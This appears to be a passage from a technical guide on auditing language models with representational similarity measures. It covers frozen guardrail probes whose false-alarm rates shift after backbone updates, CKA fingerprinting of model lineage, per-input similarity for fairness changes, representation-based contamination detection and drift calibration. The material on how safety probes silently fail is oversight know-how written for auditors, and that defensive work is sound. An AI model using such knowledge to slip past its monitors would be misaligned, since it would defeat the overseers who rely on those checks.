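Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied guardrail probes, which are linear classifiers that read a language model's activations and flag harmful prompts. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the model with an updated public version without changing the probe or threshold. The share of benign prompts that were flagged at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%.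 The probes still ranked harmful prompts above benign ones almost as well as before, and no AUC changed by more than 0.0058.

A uniform shift in scores can produce this pattern. Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their average, so that 1% of benign prompts exceed it. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, about 15% of benign prompts will exceed the threshold, but the ranking of prompts won't change.

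Shire and Kim point out that CKA uses neither the probe nor the threshold. It can also completely miss a shift in probe scores. If an update adds the same vector to every row of X, every probe score moves by the same amount, yet linear CKA, centered Procrustes distance and RSA with Euclidean distance all show zero drift.

The remedy is to store benign prompts as well as X, run those prompts through the new version and reset the threshold. In the nine comparisons from the study's first phase, this brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target without any new labels. Resetting the threshold doesn't show that the probe still catches harmful prompts, because checking that requires labelled examples of them.

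Shire and Kim also tested an early-warning check that estimates the new false-alarm rate from the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' scores. Across many layers, it flagged 91.8% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved and cleared 89.8% of the rest. A general test for any change in the distribution of scores flagged more of those cases but cleared only 54.3% of the rest. When auditors know how a representation will be used, a check designed for that use is better than a general measure of change.

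An auditor who can only query the model through an API has no representation matrix X to store. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this case as a test of the null hypothesis that the model's parameters haven't changed. The auditor still needs a baseline because a model's log-probabilities can vary between identical queries, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes.

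### Does one model descend from another?

Some developers claim to have trained a model from scratch when they have fine-tuned someone else's. Auditors can test for this with a fingerprint, a property that a model shares with its descendants but not with unrelated models. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes CKA as a fingerprint. It runs 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, through the suspect model and the suspected original, and compares their activations at layer 18.

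The fingerprint survived heavy modification of Llama-2-7B. CKA between the original and a descendant fine-tuned on 700 billion tokens was 0.996, whereas comparing their weights directly gave 0.01. Reordering the neurons, which a developer might do to hide a copy, left CKA at exactly 1.

But unrelated models can also score highly. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on base and instruction-tuned models from seven families, which gave seven related pairs and 84 unrelated ones.

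| Test | Average CKA, related models | Average CKA, unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, layer 18 | 0.997 | 0.222 |
| Tang and colleagues, ordinary CKA | 0.843 | 0.718 |
| Tang and colleagues, debiased CKA | 0.801 | 0.646 |

Every unrelated pair scored above 0.5 with ordinary CKA, the level below which REEF treats models as unrelated, according to Tang and colleagues. Debiasing didn't separate related from unrelated pairs either. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 0.685 with the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B-Base and only 0.674 with its own instruction-tuned version.

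Using only 200 inputs inflates ordinary CKA. Tang and colleagues got 0.976 for random data with 8,192 columns, as the approximation d/(d + n + 1) predicts for d columns and n inputs. This inflation can't explain the high debiased scores. When they replaced the seven base models' weights with random ones, the average debiased score fell from 0.69 to 0.46, so training had made the models more alike.

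That doesn't explain why Zhang and colleagues found such low scores for unrelated models. Their models were older and may have had less in common. The scores also depend on the inputs. The gap between related and unrelated models was about 0.8 on TruthfulQA but 0.5 on ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups. *SELF* (2025) found that REEF's scores for models unrelated to Llama-2-7B varied widely across five datasets, reaching 0.678 on film reviews. *FNF* (2026) reports CKA scores of 0.37 and 0.42 for models trained from scratch with Llama-2's architecture, and as low as 0.74 for a genuine fine-tune.

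CKA is better for ranking candidate parent models than for deciding parentage with a fixed cut-off. Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026), in *Beyond QA Matching*, took 22 models whose direct parents were publicly documented and ranked 19 possible parents using REEF, a CKA-based method. The true parent came first in 15 cases and in the top three in 21. REEF separated parents from models in other families well, with an AUC of 0.968, so the main difficulty was distinguishing close relatives. An auditor should therefore include siblings and unrelated models of the same generation in the comparison, and treat a high rank as a reason to ask for training records.

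Zeng and colleagues' own fingerprint, BReF, uses responses to perturbation instead. It edits multiple-choice questions in 13 ways, records how the probabilities of the four options shift, and compares the direction of those shifts in two models. It ranked the true parent first in all 22 cases. Comparing the probabilities themselves did so in 19, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is some evidence that perturbation provides extra information, but it comes from the method's inventors. Tang and colleagues also have a method that competes with REEF, and the two papers share an author, Hanzhou Wu.

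### Whom did a fairness intervention affect?

Suppose a lender retrains its model to rely less on applicants' postcodes. If 9,900 of 10,000 applicants have a similarity of 0.99 between the old and new versions and the other 100 have a similarity of 0.50, the average is still 0.985. Those 100 could be the applicants the lender wanted to help, or people the change affected by accident.

Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, proposed a measure called PNKA that gives each input its own score. Let K and K′ be the Gram matrices of the two representations after centering. Row i of each matrix contains input i's inner products with all the inputs, and the score is the cosine between those rows:

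PNKAᵢ = (Kᵢ · K′ᵢ) / (‖Kᵢ‖ ‖K′ᵢ‖).

A high PNKA score means the input has a similar position relative to the other inputs in both representations. Like CKA, PNKA is invariant to rotation and uniform scaling, and its average over all inputs tends to be close to the CKA score.

Kolling and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and compared them using PNKA, which gives each image its own similarity score. Overall similarity was high, but about 710 of the 10,000 test images scored below 0.85. The two networks disagreed most often about these images, and usually at least one of them classified the image wrongly. In another experiment, the researchers used PNKA to test methods for removing bias from word embeddings and found that some hadn't changed the words they targeted in the expected way.

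The most likely error is to blame the intervention for changes that any retraining would cause. The 710 images had low scores without any fairness intervention, so the lender should also retrain without the intervention and see which applicants' representations still change. A low score also doesn't show whether the model treats an applicant more fairly, so the auditor has to examine the decisions as well.

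PNKA has the same small-sample problem as ordinary CKA, because each row of its similarity matrix includes the input's inner product with itself. For unrelated random representations with d neurons and n inputs, the expected score is roughly d/(d + n − 1), or 0.89 with 4,096 neurons and 500 inputs. Leaving that entry out of each row removes most of the problem.

Jaccard similarity, which ranked first for images in the later ReSi benchmark, is an alternative that also produces a value for each input before averaging. It is easier to explain to an applicant because it counts how many of their nearest neighbours are the same in both versions.

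### Did the training data include the test questions?

A benchmark overstates a model's ability if the model has trained on the benchmark's questions, a problem called contamination. Auditors usually look for contamination in the model's outputs, because models tend to assign high probabilities to text they have memorised. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak et al., 2026) argues that this method is less reliable after reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for whole answers instead of training it to predict each token. The paper instead looks for memorisation in how the model's representations respond to perturbation.

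For each suspect question, LaRA generates several similar questions and blanks out key information in all of them. It then rewrites the blanked versions in other words and computes three quantities at every layer:

- Representation shift magnitude is how far blanking moves the suspect question's vector, in standard deviations above the average for the similar questions.
- Directional collapse is the cosine between the suspect question's shift and the average shift of the similar questions.
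- The representation stability index is how widely the rewritten versions scatter around their average, again relative to the similar questions.

For example, if blanking moves the suspect question by 8 units and the similar questions by 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the shift magnitude is (8 − 5)/1.5 = 2. Gwak and colleagues found that memorised questions generally shifted more and scattered less than clean questions, and that their shifts differed in direction.

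LaRA rescales each quantity using its median and spread on questions known to be clean, reverses the sign of the stability index, and averages the results over the layers. These are the AUCs for three publicly available reasoning models, alongside those of two output-based methods. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text.

| Model | LaRA | Perplexity | Self-Critique |
|---|---|---|---|
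| Eurus | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| LIMR | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| OLMo | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

LaRA performed best for LIMR, worse than both alternatives for Eurus, and close to chance for OLMo. Each AUC is based on only 30 training questions and 30 clean ones, so the standard error is roughly 0.06 to 0.08 and most of the differences between methods could be due to chance. Adding Self-Critique raised the AUC for Eurus to 0.73 but lowered it for LIMR to 0.47.

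The scores may also differ because the questions came from different sources, rather than because the model memorised some of them. All the clean questions came from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics contest, while the training questions came from other collections. An auditor can test for this by running LaRA on an earlier version of the model that hadn't trained on either set, because memorisation couldn't explain a difference between the two sets' scores there.

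LaRA can also be wrong about individual questions. It missed one training question because the average score was only 0.29, and it wrongly flagged an AIME question about a rotated triangle because the value for directional collapse was extreme. An auditor could use the scores to choose which questions to investigate in the training records, but shouldn't accuse a developer of contamination based on a score alone.

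### Could a fairness verdict flip?

Some fairness audits compare the model's prediction for each person with its predictions for their nearest neighbours, to test whether it treats similar people alike. In one common version, person i's score is the average of 1 − |f(i) − f(j)| over their k nearest neighbours j, where f is the model's prediction. If an applicant gets the same decision as eight of their ten neighbours, the score is 0.8. Replacing one of those eight with someone who got a different decision lowers it to 0.7. If the auditor requires at least 0.8, the result changes from pass to fail even though the model's decisions haven't changed.

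*A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (Maity, 2026) works out when this can happen. A person's margin is the distance to their nearest non-neighbour minus the distance to their furthest neighbour. If every point moves by at most ε, the distance between two people can change by up to 2ε. In the worst case, the furthest neighbour ends up 2ε further away and the nearest non-neighbour 2ε closer, so the margin shrinks by 4ε. A person whose margin is greater than 4ε therefore keeps the same neighbours.

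In the earlier lookup example, only the query moved, so a gap of 0.06 allowed shifts of up to 0.03. When every record can move as well, the limit is 0.015.

If some neighbours do change, Maity proves that the person's score changes by at most

(M/k) × |R|,

where M is the largest possible size of a pairwise score and R contains everyone who joined or left the neighbourhood. One replacement puts two people in R, so with k = 10 and M = 1 the limit is 0.2. That is cautious for scores between 0 and 1, where one replacement can change the average by at most 0.1.

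Maity tested the theory on three tables of personal data covering income, bank marketing and criminal records. With movements of up to 0.05, the largest fall in any margin was 0.047, well below the theoretical limit of 0.2. Score changes also stayed within their limit. Using the median or a trimmed mean of the neighbours' scores made the audit less volatile than using the worst neighbour's score.

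These experiments used recorded features such as age and income, not learned representations. The theorem still applies to representations if the distance satisfies the triangle inequality, but cosine distance doesn't. An auditor can instead scale every row to length 1 and use Euclidean distance, which ranks neighbours in the same order. In a large dataset, though, the tenth and eleventh neighbours may be almost equally far away, so the guarantee may cover few people.

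Maity's measure of volatility is the average change in score, not the chance that a verdict flips. A change of 0.05 would not flip the verdict for someone at 0.95 but could for someone at 0.82. The auditor should apply realistic perturbations many times, recompute the neighbours and count how many people's verdicts flip.

### Does a finding survive pruning?

An auditor may have to rely on part of a representation because the developer will prune neurons or share only some coordinates. When nobody yet knows which coordinates will be available, feature-split stability is a reasonable first check. If the score is high, a finding about how the inputs are arranged is less likely to depend on which half of the coordinates is available.

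The halves could still agree on something irrelevant, such as the currency of a transaction when the finding is about fraud. The auditor should therefore also check alignment with the task. To do this, the auditor can repeatedly draw random subsets of neurons, each the size that will remain after removal, and either correlate each subset's RDM with the label RDM or train a probe on each subset. Once the developer has chosen which neurons to remove, the auditor can use PNKA to identify the inputs whose representations change most.

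High similarity to the original model doesn't show that a pruned model still works. Zhang and colleagues pruned Llama-2-7B without retraining it, and CKA still identified Llama-2-7B as the source after they had removed 90% of the parameters, even though perplexity had become very high. A fingerprint should persist through such damage, but a test of whether the model still works should not give the damaged model a high score.

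### A calibration procedure for drift

A drift of 0.05 means little until the auditor knows how much drift harmless changes cause. The following procedure works with any measure:

1. Fix the inputs, the layer and all other settings, including centering and the treatment of tokens.
2. Collect benign variants, which are versions of the approved model with changes that the auditor has good reason to consider harmless.
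3. Compute the drift between the approved model and each variant. These scores form the null distribution.
4. Choose a threshold from the null distribution before measuring the audited version.
5. Test the audited version's behaviour, most thoroughly where the representations have changed most.

Suppose a developer supplies 19 benign variants of its chatbot, with drifts between 0.011 and 0.046, and the audited version has a drift of 0.058. If the audited version is also benign and all 20 are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their drifts is equally likely, the chance that it would have the highest drift is 1/20, or a 5% false alarm rate. The auditor doesn't have to assume that the drifts follow a bell curve. To reduce the false alarm rate to 1%, they would need 99 benign variants.

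The weak point is the assumption that the audited version is exchangeable with the 19 variants. If the variants differ from the approved model only in rounding and the audited version has had a month of fine-tuning, the audited version's high score may just reflect the different kind of change. Over a series of monthly updates, small harmless changes can also accumulate, so the newest version will often be the furthest from the approved one. In that case, comparing each update with the version just before it is fairer.

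Checking many layers also increases false alarms. With ten layers and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 50%. The remedy is the same as in the search for the best-matching pair of layers, which is to compare each version's highest score. If some layers naturally drift more than others, this comparison requires putting the layers on a common scale first.

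The threshold controls false alarms but not missed changes. To estimate how many harmful changes would go undetected, the auditor needs versions of the model with known faults, as in Ding and colleagues' counter-audit. If only 8 of 20 deliberately damaged chatbots exceed the threshold, a low drift score is weak evidence of safety.

For the final step, *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of a fixed set of requests whose outcome changes between versions. Possible outcomes include answering, abstaining, escalating the request and authorising an action. If 30 of 1,000 requests have a different outcome, behavioural drift is 3%, and the auditor can read all 30. Some changes may be improvements. This measure won't detect a correct answer that becomes wrong, so the auditor should also score the answers for correctness.

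### A permutation test for sampled answers

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single pair of answers can't show whether a change had any effect. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) address this with a permutation test in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. The test requires only sampled answers and a separate embedding model to convert each answer to a vector.

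The auditor samples k answers before the change and k after it, then computes the cosine similarities among the original answers and those between the original and new answers. The test statistic T is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of these two sets of similarities, which is zero when the distributions are identical.

Next, the auditor pools all 2k answers, randomly assigns half of them to the "original" group and recomputes T. After B such shuffles,

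p = (1 + number of shuffles with T at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B).

If 19 of 999 shuffles give a value at least as large as the observed one, p is (19 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.02. The same formula gives the 1/20 in the chatbot example, where the 19 benign variants take the place of the shuffles.

The test is valid if the 2k answers are exchangeable when the change has no effect. The auditor has to shuffle the answers rather than the similarities, because many of the similarities share an answer and so are not exchangeable.

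Rauba and colleagues tried the test by asking models a medical question with an added instruction to play a role. For GPT-4, none of the four medical roles produced a significant change, but two of the four unrelated roles, comedian and conference reviewer, did. Several smaller models changed significantly for some medical roles but not for some unrelated ones. An auditor who tests eight roles should also correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction, which Rauba and colleagues suggest, would lower the significance level from 0.05 to 0.00625.

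A non-significant result doesn't show that the answers are equivalent. The difference may be too small to detect with k samples, or the embedding model may not represent it. With enough samples, even a trivial difference will be significant. The permutation test can show that answers have changed, but the auditor needs benign variants to find out whether they have changed more than usual. The auditor can combine the two by computing T for each benign variant and using those values as the null distribution.

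The test is less useful for activations, which rarely have this randomness. Without that randomness, any consistent difference between two checkpoints is real, and the only remaining questions are how large it is and what consequences it has.

### The trouble with fixed cut-offs

Some tools provide a standard threshold instead of calibrating one. ValidMind, which makes software for testing models, has an embedding stability test that alters the input text and computes the cosine similarity between the original and altered embeddings. By default, a model passes if the average similarity is above 0.7. ValidMind warns in its documentation that the threshold may need adjusting, and lists a large spread or an unusually low minimum as signs of risk.

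A default threshold of 0.7 is convenient, but it means something different for each model and perturbation. The images with misleading text in Wani and colleagues' study would pass, with average similarities above 0.86 before the answer began, although the text changed almost a fifth of the model's answers. A collapsed model would also pass, with an average close to 1.

The same 0.7 cut-off can also be too strict. A model that separates dialects for a good reason might score 0.65 when the auditor rewrites messages in another dialect, yet still answer every question correctly. The auditor could instead base the threshold on the scores for harmless rewordings, and check that changes in meaning produce lower scores.

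### Matching questions to measures

| Question | Measure | Access needed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the model changed since sign-off? | Procrustes distance and debiased CKA with a stored reference | Activations from both versions on the same inputs, plus benign variants | Low drift while a probe or threshold that depends on the representation fails |
| Does one model descend from another? | Debiased CKA, used to rank candidate parents | Activations from the suspect, the candidates and unrelated models | Unrelated models that are as similar as relatives |
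| Whom did a fairness intervention affect? | PNKA or neighbour overlap for each person | Activations before and after, plus a version retrained without the intervention | Changes due to retraining alone |
| Did training include the test questions? | LaRA, with an output-based method | Activations for altered questions, plus questions known to be clean | Differences between sources that look like memorisation |
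| Could a fairness verdict flip? | Neighbourhood margin, then a count of flipped verdicts | Features or activations, predictions and realistic perturbations | Margins too small to guarantee anything |
| Does a finding survive pruning? | Feature-split stability, then RSA with labels or a probe | Activations and task labels | Halves that agree on something irrelevant to the task |
| Have a model's answers changed? | Permutation test on sampled answers | Queries and an embedding model | Significant differences that don't matter |
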